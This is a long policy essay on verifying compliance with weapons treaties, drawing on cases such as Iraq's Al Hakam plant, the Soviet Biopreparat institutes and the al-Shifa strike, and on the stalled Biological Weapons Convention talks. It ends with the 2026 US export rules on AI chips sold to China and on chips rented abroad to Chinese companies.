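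The accuser also risks an embarrassing result. Suppose a government is 70% sure that a building houses a weapons programme, and that an inspection would find proof half the time if the programme is there. The inspectors would then have a 65% chance of finding nothing. If they found nothing, the chance that the programme is there would still be 54%. The accuser would have good reason to remain suspicious, but the accused could cite an official report and say that the inspectors had cleared it.

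The OPCW's staff can't take that risk on the members' behalf. The Director-General said in March 2026 that he had no authority to act on his own initiative over Sudan, and that nobody had sent him a sufficiently substantiated request for more work there. The possibility of a challenge inspection may still deter some cheating, because governments may worry that a rival will one day request one. But this deterrent depends on governments believing that someone would make the request, and after almost 30 years without one, a government hiding a plant could reasonably expect that nobody will.

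## How false civilian purposes were exposed, and a true one doubted

Inspectors have exposed a false civilian purpose at least once, but with much stronger powers than the OPCW has. After Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered it to give up its biological and chemical weapons, and set up the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to make sure it did. UNSCOM could arrive without notice, fly over sites, install cameras, take samples, read records and question staff.

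One of the sites it visited was a fermentation plant called Al Hakam. According to the *Compendium*, a history of the weapons programme by UNSCOM's successor UNMOVIC, Iraq said in May 1991 that the plant would make vaccines or products such as *single-cell protein*, which is dried microbes used as animal feed. By 1995 Iraq was claiming it had only ever meant the plant to make feed.

### What the visits to Al Hakam showed

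Al Hakam did make feed, though very little. Between October 1992 and November 1994, its staff turned brewery waste into about 20 tonnes of protein. The plant's director put Iraq's needs at 200,000 to 250,000 tonnes a year, so even in its best year the plant met less than 0.005% of them. It also made 40 to 50 tonnes a year of a bacterial pesticide that farmers disliked. But the low output was weak evidence of a hidden purpose, because trade sanctions had left the plant short of spare parts.

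UNSCOM had 16 cameras at Al Hakam by April 1995, but they could record only the plant's work at the time, which was civilian. The dispute was about why Iraq had built it in 1988 and what the plant had made before the war.

*Iraq and Chemical & Biological Warfare*, a draft chronology (Guthrie and Perry Robinson, 2007), summarises a former UNSCOM official's account of an inspection of the Al Hakam plant in April 1994. The inspection team reportedly concluded that nobody could use the plant for biological weapons because it lacked the containment equipment that keeps dangerous organisms from escaping. This conclusion infuriated some of the inspectors, and it was wrong. Iraq later admitted making anthrax there in 1989 and 1990, so the staff had worked without that equipment.

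A year later UNSCOM reached a different conclusion about the building, and the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995) of 10 April gives its reasons. The original design had included expensive features suited to toxic or infectious material, which a feed plant doesn't handle. The animal house had fine filters on both incoming and outgoing air. Iraq said the filters stopped animal diseases from spreading, but UNSCOM replied that a building where animals were only fed didn't need such filters. The layout and security resembled those of a military site. Iraq also claimed to have planned one of the world's largest single-cell protein plants, yet it could not produce any public announcement of it.

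Each of these features could have had an innocent explanation. A secretive government might guard an ordinary factory, and an engineer might order better filters than the job required. Together, the features made the feed story unlikely, but they didn't show that anyone had grown a weapon there.

### Balancing the growth medium

The quantities were harder for Iraq to explain. Bacteria need a nutrient mixture, or *growth medium*. An Iraqi purchasing office imported nearly 39 tonnes of it in 1988. Iraq said the medium was for hospital laboratories, which grow bacteria from patients to identify infections. By Iraq's own figures, its hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year.

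UNSCOM found about 22 tonnes still in storage. The material balance below uses UNSCOM's figures and assumes, in Iraq's favor, that hospitals met all their needs from this one purchase.

| Growth medium | Kilograms |
|---|---|
| Imported in 1988 | 39,000 |
| Found in storage | 22,000 |
| Missing | 17,000 |
| Most that hospitals would have used, 1988–1994 | 1,400 |
| Still unexplained | 15,600 |

The original purchase would have lasted the hospitals at least 195 years, but the manufacturer guaranteed the medium for only four or five. The missing part was 44% of the total, far more than errors in weighing the drums could explain.

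Iraq said the missing medium had gone to hospitals in 1989, and that rioters had destroyed all of it, along with the records, after the Gulf War. If so, Iraq had sent some hospitals enough to supply the whole country for 85 years. Iraq also said it had sent none to regions without riots, such as Baghdad, so no hospital had any left for inspectors to weigh. The government had not sent replacements to the looted hospitals, although it had tonnes of the same medium in store.

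The size of the drums was also evidence. Medium spoils quickly once opened, so hospital laboratories normally buy it in packs of 0.1 to 1 kilogram, but the imported medium came in drums of 25 to 100 kilograms. The imports also didn't include the types that hospitals used most, though they were suitable for growing anthrax and the bacterium that produces botulinum toxin.

Iraq called the purchase a one-off mistake, but UNSCOM found more large packages in the country and had information that Iraq bought more in 1989 and 1990. The Trench's *Biological weapon monitoring in Iraq* gives higher totals, 42 tonnes imported and 20 missing, possibly because it counts some of these later purchases. Meanwhile, the health ministry had kept buying small packs through its own import office. It ordered a few kilograms of two types only months after the other office had bought more than two tonnes of the same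 ones.

### What the suppliers added

Suppliers could tell UNSCOM about orders they had never filled, which no visit to the plant could have revealed. A potential supplier said Iraq had ordered another fine air filtration system, for the laboratory building at Al Hakam. Iraq denied it, and when inspectors asked for the building's ventilation plan, Iraq said that page of the plans was missing. Another supplier confirmed that the purchasing office had tried to order virulent strains of anthrax.

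The purchasing office belonged to the trade ministry on paper, but its staff worked for the research centre that ran the weapons programme. UNMOVIC quotes a 1986 instruction that the office would be "the civilian cover" for the centre.

Iraq had also lied on an end-user certificate, the document in which a buyer tells an exporting government where equipment will go. It bought a fermenter for Al Hakam but named a different site and organisation. An end-use check at the declared address might have exposed the lie, since the fermenter wasn't there. Export controls stopped one purchase, of a 5,000-litre fermenter, because the seller could not get a licence. Iraq instead moved nine smaller fermenters to Al Hakam from a veterinary vaccine laboratory.

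UNSCOM needed both its inspectors' visits and information about Iraq's purchases. The visits showed how much growth medium was left, how it was packed and what the buildings looked like. Import information and suppliers' statements showed what Iraq had bought or tried to buy, and undermined Iraq's explanations. With only the visits, UNSCOM would have found 22 tonnes of a legal product and not known that another 17 had existed.

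### Iraq's admission, and what stayed unknown

Britain's Iraq Inquiry, which examined the country's role in the 2003 war, records that UNSCOM tried to account for Iraq's equipment and growth medium in autumn 1994. The attempt strengthened UNSCOM's suspicion of Al Hakam. Iraq produced papers showing deliveries to the health ministry, then admitted that it had "recreated" them. According to *Iraq's Biological Weapons Program*, the evidence came out just as at least two members of the Security Council were pressing to lift the trade sanctions, and it convinced them that Iraq was hiding a major programme.

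The United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995), dated 20 June, reports that Iraq had offered to settle the biological questions later that month if the prospects for lifting sanctions looked good. On 1 July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had run an offensive biological programme and had made large quantities of two agents at Al Hakam, but it still denied putting them into weapons.

Iraq disclosed the rest after Hussein Kamel, the general who had overseen the weapons programmes, left for Jordan on 7 August. Ten days later it withdrew its formal declaration of 4 August and admitted filling 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads. UNSCOM also obtained a large store of documents. Iraq's first confession came five weeks before Kamel left, so his departure explains only the second.

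Even after Iraq confessed, UNSCOM couldn't account for all the material. In the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995) of 11 October, UNSCOM said it strongly suspected that Iraq had adjusted its agent production figures to explain the missing medium. Iraq eventually declared about 8,400 litres of concentrated anthrax, while UNMOVIC estimated that the fermenters could have made 11,700. In January 1999 UNSCOM told the United Nations that it couldn't present a biological material balance because neither side of the balance had a firm basis.

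So the balance could show that Iraq's hospital story was false, but not how much anthrax Iraq had made or whether any was left. In February 2003, the US Secretary of State, Colin Powell, told the Security Council that Iraq had not accounted for the anthrax it could have produced. After the invasion, American-led investigators found no stocks. UNMOVIC later concluded that Iraq may have made more than it declared, but found no evidence that any of it had escaped destruction in 1991. Unexplained tonnes are therefore much stronger evidence that the owner's account is false than that the material still exists.

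### The Soviet institutes

The Soviet Union hid a far larger programme in a similar way. In the 1970s it created Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that officially developed vaccines and other medicines. Some of this work was real, but the network also developed biological weapons, even though the Soviet Union had joined the BWC.

Western governments had suspected a programme for years when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989. He described the network's military purpose and named institutes, so the British and American governments knew which sites to ask to visit. They pressed the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, who agreed to let them visit four in January 1991.

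David Kelly, a British microbiologist on the team, described the visits in *The Trilateral Agreement* (2002). At Obolensk, near Moscow, the hosts kept the visitors out of some laboratories by claiming that quarantine rules applied. At Koltsovo in Siberia, technical staff said they worked on smallpox, but senior officials then contradicted them. In Leningrad, the hosts said that machines the visitors saw were for grinding salt. The machines could grind material into fine particles, which is useful for making an agent that people inhale.

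The team could confirm that the equipment existed and suited a weapons programme, but couldn't make the hosts explain it truthfully or open every door. The Soviet government maintained that the work was defensive, and vaccine researchers do need dangerous organisms and may test them as aerosols. Kelly and his colleagues didn't believe the Soviet account, partly because Pasechnik had already told their governments what the institutes were for.

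The decisive changes were political. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, acknowledged the programme in 1992. Kanatjan Alibekov, Biopreparat's former deputy head, moved to the United States the same year and described the production plants, including one at Stepnogorsk in newly independent Kazakhstan. In 1995 Kazakhstan let American officials into the plant, where they found ten 20,000-litre fermenters. They could confirm Alibekov's account of the equipment because the state that had hidden the plant no longer controlled it.

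Russia, Britain and the United States agreed on further visits in September 1992, and British and American teams saw several more civilian sites in Russia in 1993 and 1994. Russia never opened its main military biological institutes to them, and the arrangement collapsed. The visits therefore did not establish whether the military had stopped its work, which was the most important question after Yeltsin promised to end the programme.

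Soviet visits to American sites did not reassure Moscow. Alibekov, by then known as Ken Alibek, recalled in *Biohazard* (1999) that he saw no sign of an active weapons programme on his tour in December 1991. His superiors still wanted a report accusing the United States of having one. A host with nothing to hide may therefore gain little from allowing visits if the visiting government has already decided what to conclude.

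### The factory at al-Shifa

Governments can also mistake a civilian plant for a weapons plant. Critics say the United States did so on 20 August 1998, when its cruise missiles destroyed the al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Khartoum, Sudan. Thirteen days earlier, al-Qaeda had bombed two American embassies in East Africa. US officials said the factory was involved in making the nerve agent VX and had links to al-Qaeda's leader, Osama bin Laden.

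Their main physical evidence was a soil sample that an agent working for the CIA had secretly collected near the factory. The US government said a laboratory had found EMPTA in it, a chemical used in one method of making VX. To get from the sample to a weapons plant, US officials had to make several inferences:

1. The agent collected the soil where he said he did, and nobody contaminated it.
2. The laboratory identified the chemical correctly.
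3. The EMPTA came from the factory and not from a neighbour or a passing shipment.
4. Someone at the factory was making or storing it for use in VX.

If each step had an 80% chance of being right, given that the earlier ones were, the whole conclusion would have a 41% chance of being right. A link to bin Laden would be a further step.

Critics disputed almost every step of the government's case. It relied on one sample, and the government didn't publish the laboratory data. Some chemists suggested that the laboratory might have confused EMPTA with a similar compound from a pesticide. EMPTA also had possible uses in research, although US officials said they knew of no commercial ones. The factory's owner, Salah Idris, commissioned tests of samples from the ruins, and a chemist at Boston University reported no trace of EMPTA. Those tests were also open to doubt, because they took place after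 the explosion and Idris was paying for them.

The government also knew little about the factory. Officials first said that it made no medicines, but it was an important supplier of them in Sudan. They learned only after the strike that Idris had bought it a few months earlier. Foreigners who had worked there or visited described an ordinary factory with little security. Michael Barletta (1998) reviewed the public evidence in *Chemical Weapons in the Sudan* and judged that al-Shifa had probably played no part in making chemical weapons.

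Making medicines didn't by itself prove that al-Shifa was purely civilian, because Al Hakam had made real animal feed. But at Al Hakam, UNSCOM had a quantity that the civilian work couldn't explain. Nobody gave a comparable figure for EMPTA at al-Shifa, or identified equipment there for making it.

Clinton administration officials continued to defend the strike. William Cohen, the former defence secretary, told the 9/11 Commission in 2004 that the factory had received money from a Sudanese military corporation in which bin Laden had invested. He also said that intelligence had linked the factory's management to the head of Iraq's VX programme. Officials argued that after the embassy bombings they couldn't risk leaving a possible nerve-agent plant intact. That argument may justify acting on a modest probability, but it isn't evidence that the plant made nerve agent. The commission reported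 that Clinton and his senior advisers stood by their judgement, and that no independent evidence had emerged to support the CIA's assessment.

An inspection before the strike might have helped, but Sudan didn't join the CWC until 1999, so the United States couldn't have requested a challenge inspection. After the strike, Sudan asked the UN to investigate, and the United States opposed the request. The missiles had already destroyed most of what inspectors would have wanted to see, including the production equipment.

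### Who held the evidence

Quantities were the most influential evidence in Iraq, and insiders' accounts were the most influential in the Soviet case. Insiders can explain what equipment is for, but they can also make things up. An Iraqi defector known as Curveball told German intelligence about mobile biological weapons laboratories, and the United States used his story in its case for war in 2003. He later admitted that he had invented it. Pasechnik's account was more reliable, partly because visitors could compare it with the buildings they saw and what their hosts told them there.

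Suspicious features mainly helped inspectors decide what to ask next. The filters at Al Hakam led inspectors to ask for a ventilation plan, and the grinding machines in Leningrad led to the answer about salt. A bad answer was often better evidence than the feature itself, but inspectors could get answers only where the host had to let them in and felt some pressure to reply.

That pressure was unusual. Iraq had lost a war, was under sanctions, and had to satisfy UNSCOM before it could sell its oil freely again. UNSCOM's work there had cost about $100 million by the end of 1995, not counting the staff and aircraft that governments lent it. Its running costs for this one country were around $20 million a year, more than half of what the OPCW budgeted in 2023 for verification and inspections worldwide. The Soviet Union opened its institutes while seeking better relations with the West, and the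 Stepnogorsk plant became accessible only because the country broke up.

Inspectors need less power over the owner to use supplier records, because the seller keeps them in another country, where the owner can't "recreate" them. But they do need the seller's government to cooperate. In January 1999, almost eight years after the Gulf War, UNSCOM was still waiting for several governments to answer its questions about what Iraq had bought.

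## Why the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors

UNSCOM could search Al Hakam because Iraq had lost a war. The Biological Weapons Convention gives nobody such powers over its members, though they spent ten years trying to agree on weaker inspection powers. Revill, Borrie and Lennane (2022), in *Back to the Future for Verification in the Biological Disarmament Regime?*, link this attempt to the Gulf War, which drew attention to the convention's lack of checks just as the end of the Cold War was speeding up talks on the Chemical Weapons Convention and its inspection system.

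### The protocol that failed

In 1991 the treaty's members asked a group of government experts, usually called VEREX, to study possible verification measures. The experts assessed 21 measures in 1992 and 1993. Governments could carry out some from a distance, such as collecting declarations or studying satellite images. Others required a visit, for instance to interview staff, audit records or take samples. In September 1993 the experts reported that combinations of these measures would strengthen the treaty, but warned that some of the technology had shortcomings or was hard to buy.

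Combining weak measures can help a lot, but only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose five measures each have a 20% chance of exposing a hidden programme. If the chances are independent, there is a 67% chance that at least one will expose it. But a government that cleans a laboratory before a visit will probably also coach the staff and rewrite the records, so the real figure could be much closer to 20%.

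In 1994 the treaty's members set up the Ad Hoc Group to negotiate a legally binding protocol. It met for 24 sessions between 1995 and 2001. Besides verification, the protocol was supposed to cover definitions, confidence-building measures and Article X, the treaty's promise of cooperation in peaceful biology. Many developing countries cared most about Article X.

The drafts show how little the delegations had agreed on. Under a text by the BWC Ad Hoc Group (1997), each member would send an initial declaration to a new organisation within 60 days of the protocol taking effect. Square brackets marked wording that was still in dispute, including the 60 days, the organisation and even the word "verification". A later draft by the group defined a "requesting" state as one that had asked for an investigation, with "a visit or" in brackets, so delegations had apparently not agreed whether one member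 could request a visit to another. Revill and colleagues count 1,222 opening brackets in the last version.

In 2001 the group's chair, the Hungarian ambassador Tibor Tóth, tried to break the deadlock with a compromise text that had three main tools:

- *Declarations.* Each year, members would report biodefence programmes, high-containment laboratories, vaccine plants and certain other work with dangerous organisms.
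- *Visits.* A new organisation would pick declared sites at random and send a small team for a couple of days, with about two weeks' notice. The host government would decide how much the team saw.
- *Investigations.* A member that suspected another of breaking the treaty could request an investigation of an alleged attack or of a particular facility. A facility investigation would need the approval of a majority on an executive council, whereas the CWC lets a challenge inspection go ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it.

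On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the group that the United States rejected the text because it would be ineffective. Revill and colleagues add that Washington wanted to protect secrets about its biodefence work, and that American drug and biotechnology companies feared the theft of commercial information. The talks collapsed. At the treaty's review conference that December, the United States proposed ending the group's mandate, and the conference broke off for a year.

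Many governments blamed the United States, but the protocol had other opponents. In May 2001 China, Cuba, Iran, Pakistan and three other countries had called for a return to the bracketed draft. Most Western governments had already stopped saying "verification" and spoke instead of "enhancing confidence" in compliance. The American decision ended the talks, but they might well have failed without it.

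### The case that nobody can verify the treaty

The American objection rested on an older argument that inspections are the wrong tool for biology. Its premises differ in strength.

*Small stocks grow quickly, so measuring them reveals little.* A programme can start from a single vial. If the vial holds a million bacteria and they double every hour, there will be about a thousand trillion after 30 hours, roughly enough for a 1,000-litre fermenter. In practice this would take several days, because staff must move the culture through a series of larger vessels. An inspector who finds no stockpile therefore learns little about what the plant could hold next month.

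Large quantities of bacteria need large quantities of growth medium, and Iraq's missing tonnes of it helped to expose its programme. But checking for missing medium only works for programmes of that size. In her contribution to Lele, Littlewood and colleagues (2024), *The Focus and Function of BWC Verification*, the Russian political scientist Anastasia Malygina thinks a modern programme could be more compact, more mobile and easier to hide than people imagined 30 or 50 years ago. Making enough to fill missile warheads would still leave a large gap in a material balance, but making a few hundred grams for an assassination or sabotage might leave none.

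*The equipment is ordinary.* Breweries, vaccine makers and universities all use fermenters, and there are far more of them than any inspectorate could visit. Inspecting only the laboratories with the strictest containment wouldn't be enough. *Strengthening compliance and verification under the Biological Weapons Convention* (Zakaria and Naik, 2025) points out that a weapon could also come from a less secure laboratory, or from a network of small ones with benchtop DNA synthesisers.

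The American public health researcher Matthew Shearer, another of the four experts, accepts that there is too much biology going on to assess all of it, but points out that inspections under the CWC and the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty don't cover everything either. This is a good answer to anyone who demands complete coverage, but it is less helpful in deciding where to look. OPCW inspectors can begin with plants that handle listed chemicals, but Zakaria and Naik consider lists of dangerous organisms inadequate, since scientists can now turn a seemingly harmless organism into a deadly one. They warn that such lists may create a false sense of security.

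They would instead watch for indicators such as unusual purchases by laboratories, strange patterns of disease, a sudden burden on hospitals, and work on new medical countermeasures. An ordinary epidemic could produce all four. These indicators might help a government decide what to ask about, but they would be weak grounds for an accusation.

*Defensive research resembles offensive research.* The Soviet government had relied on this overlap to explain its institutes. In September 2001, soon after the United States rejected the protocol, The New York Times reported that the CIA had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb, and that Pentagon contractors had built a small germ factory in Nevada from commercially available equipment. US officials said the projects were defensive and helped them understand what an enemy could do. That may well have been true, but the US government would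 probably not have accepted the same explanation from Iraq.

Requiring declarations can make this problem easier, but it doesn't solve it. If every member must declare its biodefence projects, inspectors can report an undeclared one as a breach without working out what it was for. The United States had left these projects out of its yearly reports to other members. Under a binding rule, that omission would have been easier to establish than the purpose of the bomb. But a government could declare a weapons project as defence, and inspectors would again have to judge its purpose.

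*Inspections would expose drug companies' secrets.* A production strain can be very valuable, and a visitor might carry away a few cells on a sleeve. Chemical companies had similar worries about the CWC but accepted it. Nikita Smidovich, a former UNSCOM inspector quoted by Revill and colleagues, attributes this partly to "historical guilt" over the industry's part in chemical warfare. Drug companies felt no such guilt about biological weapons.

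Supporters of inspections reply that managed access works for chemical plants and could work for biological ones. Tóth's text went further by letting the host decide what visitors saw. That protected the companies but gave a dishonest government an easy way to keep visitors out of a room that held evidence of weapons work. The American complaints that the protocol was too weak and that it put secrets at risk could both be true, because a visit might reveal an honest company's methods and still miss a weapons programme that had prepared for it.

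*A clean result would give false assurance.* If inspectors were likely to miss a weapons programme, their favourable report could protect it by making other governments less suspicious. This is the strongest of the premises because, if true, it makes weak inspections worse than none. It depends on governments taking "we found nothing" to mean "there is nothing", and inspectors can make that mistake less likely by saying how much they were able to check.

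### Judgement instead of proof

Zakaria and Naik go further and propose replacing the choice between "compliant" and "not compliant" with a scale. It would run from full compliance, through a stage where a country is still building its capacity, to deliberate violation. Ratings would draw on sources including visits, the yearly reports to other members, countries' reports to the World Health Organization, and open-source intelligence. A country could appeal against its rating.

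The scale would allow for the many members that have weak biosecurity laws because they lack money or staff, and it could help direct aid to them. But it mixes the quality of a country's laboratory rules with whether the country has a secret weapons programme. The quality of the rules is fairly easy to check, but it is weak evidence of whether a secret programme exists. The Soviet Union had plenty of skilled microbiologists and could presumably have scored well on capacity despite its secret programme. If a single grade covered both, a government could raise its score by improving its laboratory rules, which other countries worry about less.

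Shearer avoids this by separating the tasks. He would use "verification" for checking whether members are carrying out their treaty obligations, which requires objective evidence about something specific. He would use "compliance assessment" for deciding whether a particular activity is permitted. An inspector could then verify that a country has passed a law against biological weapons, or that a declared laboratory exists, without claiming to have verified what its scientists intend.

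The four experts also disagree about who should do the checking. Malygina wants mandatory reporting and methods that all members agree on and apply without discrimination. The Canadian policy analyst Jeremy Littlewood says verification can be done nationally or regionally and doesn't have to treat every country alike. His version could begin without a new treaty. But a finding by one group of allies would probably not persuade their rivals, and persuading rivals is much of the reason for having an international inspectorate.

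### Trial inspections

Several governments tested inspections during the talks. In 1993 Canada and the Netherlands jointly tested some of VEREX's measures at a large vaccine plant. Britain held a practice inspection at a pharmaceutical pilot plant the same year and made a practice visit with Brazil in 1996. Australia ran a trial at a biological production plant. The teams toured the buildings, spoke to staff and went through records. The British trials suggested that a company could protect its secrets and still let visitors see enough to judge whether the work matched its description.

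These results answer much of the drug companies' objection. They provide very little evidence about whether inspectors would catch a cheat, because the hosts volunteered and, as far as anyone knows, had nothing to hide. To test detection, governments would need a host that had secretly set up an illicit production run, and inspectors who didn't know whether they were visiting that plant or an innocent one. Governments could repeat the exercise to estimate how often inspectors missed violations and how often they raised false alarms.

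The Nevada factory came a little closer to such a test. Its builders wanted to find out how easily someone could assemble a germ plant without attracting attention, and they reportedly did so. But nobody tested whether inspectors inside the plant could have recognised its purpose.

A voluntary visit also has to convince people who weren't there. In November 2018, experts from 17 countries spent two days at the Lugar Center, a laboratory in Georgia that the United States had paid for and that Russia had accused of weapons work. They reported finding nothing inconsistent with peaceful purposes, but Russia continued to make the accusation.

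### Reports, consultations and complaints

The members exchange yearly reports, known as *confidence-building measures*, in place of inspections. They agreed on these reports in 1986 and expanded them in 1991. The forms cover high-containment laboratories, biodefence, unusual outbreaks, relevant laws, vaccine plants and any past weapons programmes. No treaty article requires the reports. For most of the system's history, fewer than half the members filed one. About half did in 2021, a record at the time, and the share has since risen somewhat. Some governments let only other members read theirs.

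A missing report is a poor warning sign because so many innocent countries don't file one either. Suppose one of the treaty's roughly 190 members has a secret programme and 90 members fail to report. Even if the violator is certain to be among those 90, each has only about a 1% chance of being the one with the programme. A false report could be more revealing, but only if another government knows enough to recognise that it is false.

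Under Article V, members can consult each other about a problem. Cuba used it in 1997 to accuse the United States of dropping crop-eating insects from an aircraft, and the consultations reached no definite conclusion. Russia used it in September 2022 over American-supported laboratories in Ukraine, and that meeting also ended without agreement.

A member that is still dissatisfied can complain to the UN Security Council under Article VI, which obliges members to cooperate with any investigation the Council starts. In October 2022, Russia became the first member to use this article. Only Russia and China voted for the investigation Russia proposed. The United States, Britain and France voted against it, and the other ten Council members abstained. The procedure would work even less well against a permanent member such as Russia, which could veto an investigation of itself.

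The UN Secretary-General can investigate an alleged attack, but not a factory making an agent that nobody has used yet. Revill and colleagues suggest that members agree in advance on how to handle consultations, refer an accusation to the Council, and investigate a suspect facility. They also propose a second VEREX to look at newer techniques such as microbial forensics, which uses genetic and other traces to work out where an organism came from. Clearer procedures would make it harder to stall a complaint but couldn't remove the veto.

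### The working group's last week

Verification returned to the agenda in December 2022, when the members set up a working group to strengthen the treaty. Its mandate includes developing "specific and effective measures, including possible legally-binding measures" (BWC Working Group, *Draft final report of the Working Group*, 2025). The group has until the end of 2026 to report to the next review conference, due in 2027.

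The working group's report is unlikely to propose inspectors. Its main proposal on verification is for the review conference to create another working group, open to all members, to discuss the subject further. According to CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), there was already clear consensus on this in February. The draft report also proposes a body to give scientific advice, another to help countries with peaceful biology, and a larger support unit. Delegates have agreed to expand the unit but have left the number of staff blank.

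Delegations had agreed to about half of the draft when the December 2025 session ended (CBW Events, 2025). By the end of the latest session, on 21 August 2026, they had agreed to 93.5% of it, either formally or in informal talks, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). A deal is further off than that figure suggests. Informal agreements can still fall through, as several did on the session's first day when delegates reached the formal meeting. Even the formal agreements bind nobody until the members accept the whole report, and the remaining text includes some of the oldest disputes.

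One is about trade. Some importing countries want to be able to challenge refusals to export biological equipment to them, while exporting countries want to keep the right to decide what might help a weapons programme. CBW Events calls this probably the hardest issue. The two sides agreed on one paragraph about it in August, but part of the text remained open.

Delegates at the February session argued over which obligations verification should cover. The United States wanted the future group to concentrate on the bans on acquiring and keeping weapons and the duty to destroy existing ones. Many others wanted a wider scope, and some wanted to include peaceful cooperation. In August a Dutch facilitator offered a compromise based on Article I. According to a UN transcript, the group would discuss prohibited activities, agents and toxins "including quantities", and equipment and means of delivery.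 Delegates accepted almost all of this part of the text. The inclusion of quantities is notable because critics have often called them useless for biology.

Governments have had more trouble with the term "legally binding". Some argue that a system without legal force can't verify anything, and others would combine binding rules with voluntary ones. The United States raised questions about the term again in August.

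CBW Events reports that the vast majority of delegations broadly support the draft's direction, and names Iran and Russia as the two that have objected in recent sessions. The United States has also held out on particular points, such as whether non-members of the treaty, like the European Union, can pay into a cooperation fund. Because the group works by consensus, any one of these governments can block the report. Occasionally they agree, as when Iran and the United States both asked for more time to consider a text on the yearly reports. The members accepted a revised version that afternoon.

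The final session runs from 7 to 11 December. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, said in August that he was optimistic about a deal but warned that without one "the whole process risks imploding". If the members do agree, the chair wants the 2027 conference to put parts of the report into effect at once, because some decisions might otherwise have to wait for the following conference, in 2032.

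A few delegates have begun to ask whether another forum would work better, and CBW Events suggests the 1925 Geneva Protocol as the obvious choice. Members could use it to improve investigations of alleged attacks without reopening the dispute over peaceful cooperation. But the Protocol covers only the use of biological weapons, so it would give nobody a reason to visit a vaccine plant that was secretly making them.

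## End-use rules for AI chips and data centers

No treaty restricts what people compute on AI chips, and no inspectorate checks it. The closest thing to an international rule on how the chips are used is American export law, which still applies to advanced chips after they leave the United States. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued two such rules in 2026, one in January on sales of certain chips to China and one in November on chips in other countries that Chinese companies use over the internet.

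### Selling H200s to China

Nvidia's H200 is a data-center chip for training and running AI models. BIS used to presume that it would refuse licences to export it to China. Since 15 January 2026, BIS has decided case by case on chips with a *total processing performance* (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth (how fast the chip can exchange data with its memory) below 6,500 gigabytes per second (Federal Register, 2026).

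TPP is the number of trillions of operations a chip can do per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The H200 can do about 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 15,832. According to a law-firm article in the National Law Review (2026), AMD's MI325X is just under the limit at 20,919, while Nvidia's newer B200 is far over it at 36,000.

The exporter has to certify nine things, some of which protect American buyers. For instance, the exports must not delay orders from customers in the United States, and the aggregate TPP sent to China and Macau can be at most half of what American customers have received of the same product. If American customers have received 400,000 H200s, up to 200,000 can go to China and Macau. BIS can check this against sales and shipping records, but the cap doesn't depend on how many chips the Chinese buyer needs. Under the chemical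 weapons treaty, by contrast, a quantity has to fit the owner's stated purpose.

The exporter also certifies that the chips are not for military, military-intelligence or weapons-of-mass-destruction purposes, and that no barred party will get remote access to them. It describes the customer's physical security and "know your customer" procedures, the checks a company makes on its own clients. It lists every intended remote user located or headquartered in China, Russia, Iran or five other places.

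If the customer rents out computing, the exporter must verify three more promises, through the customer if necessary. The customer promises to keep barred parties out. It also promises not to pass on the *weights* (the internal numbers that make up a model) of any model trained on the chips to anyone the application didn't name, unless BIS agrees. Finally, it promises not to give barred parties remote access to algorithms trained on the chips. These promises cover what the chips produce as well as the chips themselves, which makes sense because someone can copy a finished model and run it elsewhere.

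The rule requires one independent measurement of the chip's performance. Before each shipment, an American laboratory with no financial stake in the deal tests a sample that it chooses. It confirms that the TPP, the memory bandwidth and two other specifications are no higher than the exporter stated. The test is good evidence of capacity, but it can't show how the chips are used because it ends before they leave the United States.

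BIS therefore learns about use mostly from the Chinese customer, through an exporter that wants to make the sale. The rule commits BIS to "routinely confirm the accuracy of relevant elements" of the certifications, using any methods it considers appropriate, but sets no schedule. BIS expected the change to bring 100 more applications a year and 28.3 more hours of paperwork, or about 17 minutes per application. Agencies often make such estimates carelessly, but an exporter could hardly describe a Chinese cloud company's customer checks in 17 minutes, let alone test them.

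### Renting chips outside China

A Chinese company that couldn't buy advanced chips could apparently still rent them abroad. According to the National Law Review article, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of American AI chips in this period, partly because data centers there served Chinese customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule that took effect on 19 November, is meant to stop such rentals.

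Under the new rule, a seller needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a foreign data center that gives, or will give, covered companies access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP. A company is covered if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China. BIS decides licence applications case by case.

The H100 and H200 each have a TPP of 15,832, so the threshold of 12 million is equivalent to 758 H100s, as the National Law Review article calculates, or 334 B200s. This is a small cluster by the standards of leading AI companies. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had more than 2,000 times as much computing power at the end of 2025. The AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era framework that BIS never enforced, would have let each customer receive chips totalling 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence.

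Suppose a Malaysian data center has 4,000 H100s. It rents 500 to a company in Shanghai and 300 to a Singaporean company with a Chinese parent. Neither tenant reaches the threshold alone, but BIS appears to add their chips together, and the combined 12.7 million TPP is enough to reach it. Moving some of the chips to another building wouldn't lower the total if the two sites share work over a network, because the rule counts linked data centers as one. The same tenants could rent 800 chips in Texas without triggering the rule, since those chips were never exported.

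The threshold measures capacity rather than work done. A tenant could run 700 H100s all year, for 6.1 million chip-hours, and stay below it. A tenant that rented 1,000 for a weekend would apparently exceed it, despite using at most 48,000 chip-hours. Capacity is a crude measure of what a company can train, but it makes the rule easier to apply because a rental contract shows how many chips a tenant can use, without anyone having to examine the jobs.

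BIS also expects the seller to obtain records of how the data center screens tenants, including whether anyone in a covered country owns or controls them. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the rule can apply to a tenant from an uncovered country that trains models for a Chinese company or provides models to one. A server manufacturer may therefore also have to ask a data center about its tenants' clients.

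If the data center can't or won't answer, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use. The seller has to resolve the doubt before shipping or get a licence. BIS therefore doesn't need to prove what the chips computed to act against a seller that ships anyway. The presumption gives an honest data center a reason to keep records, but it does little against one that answers with false documents.

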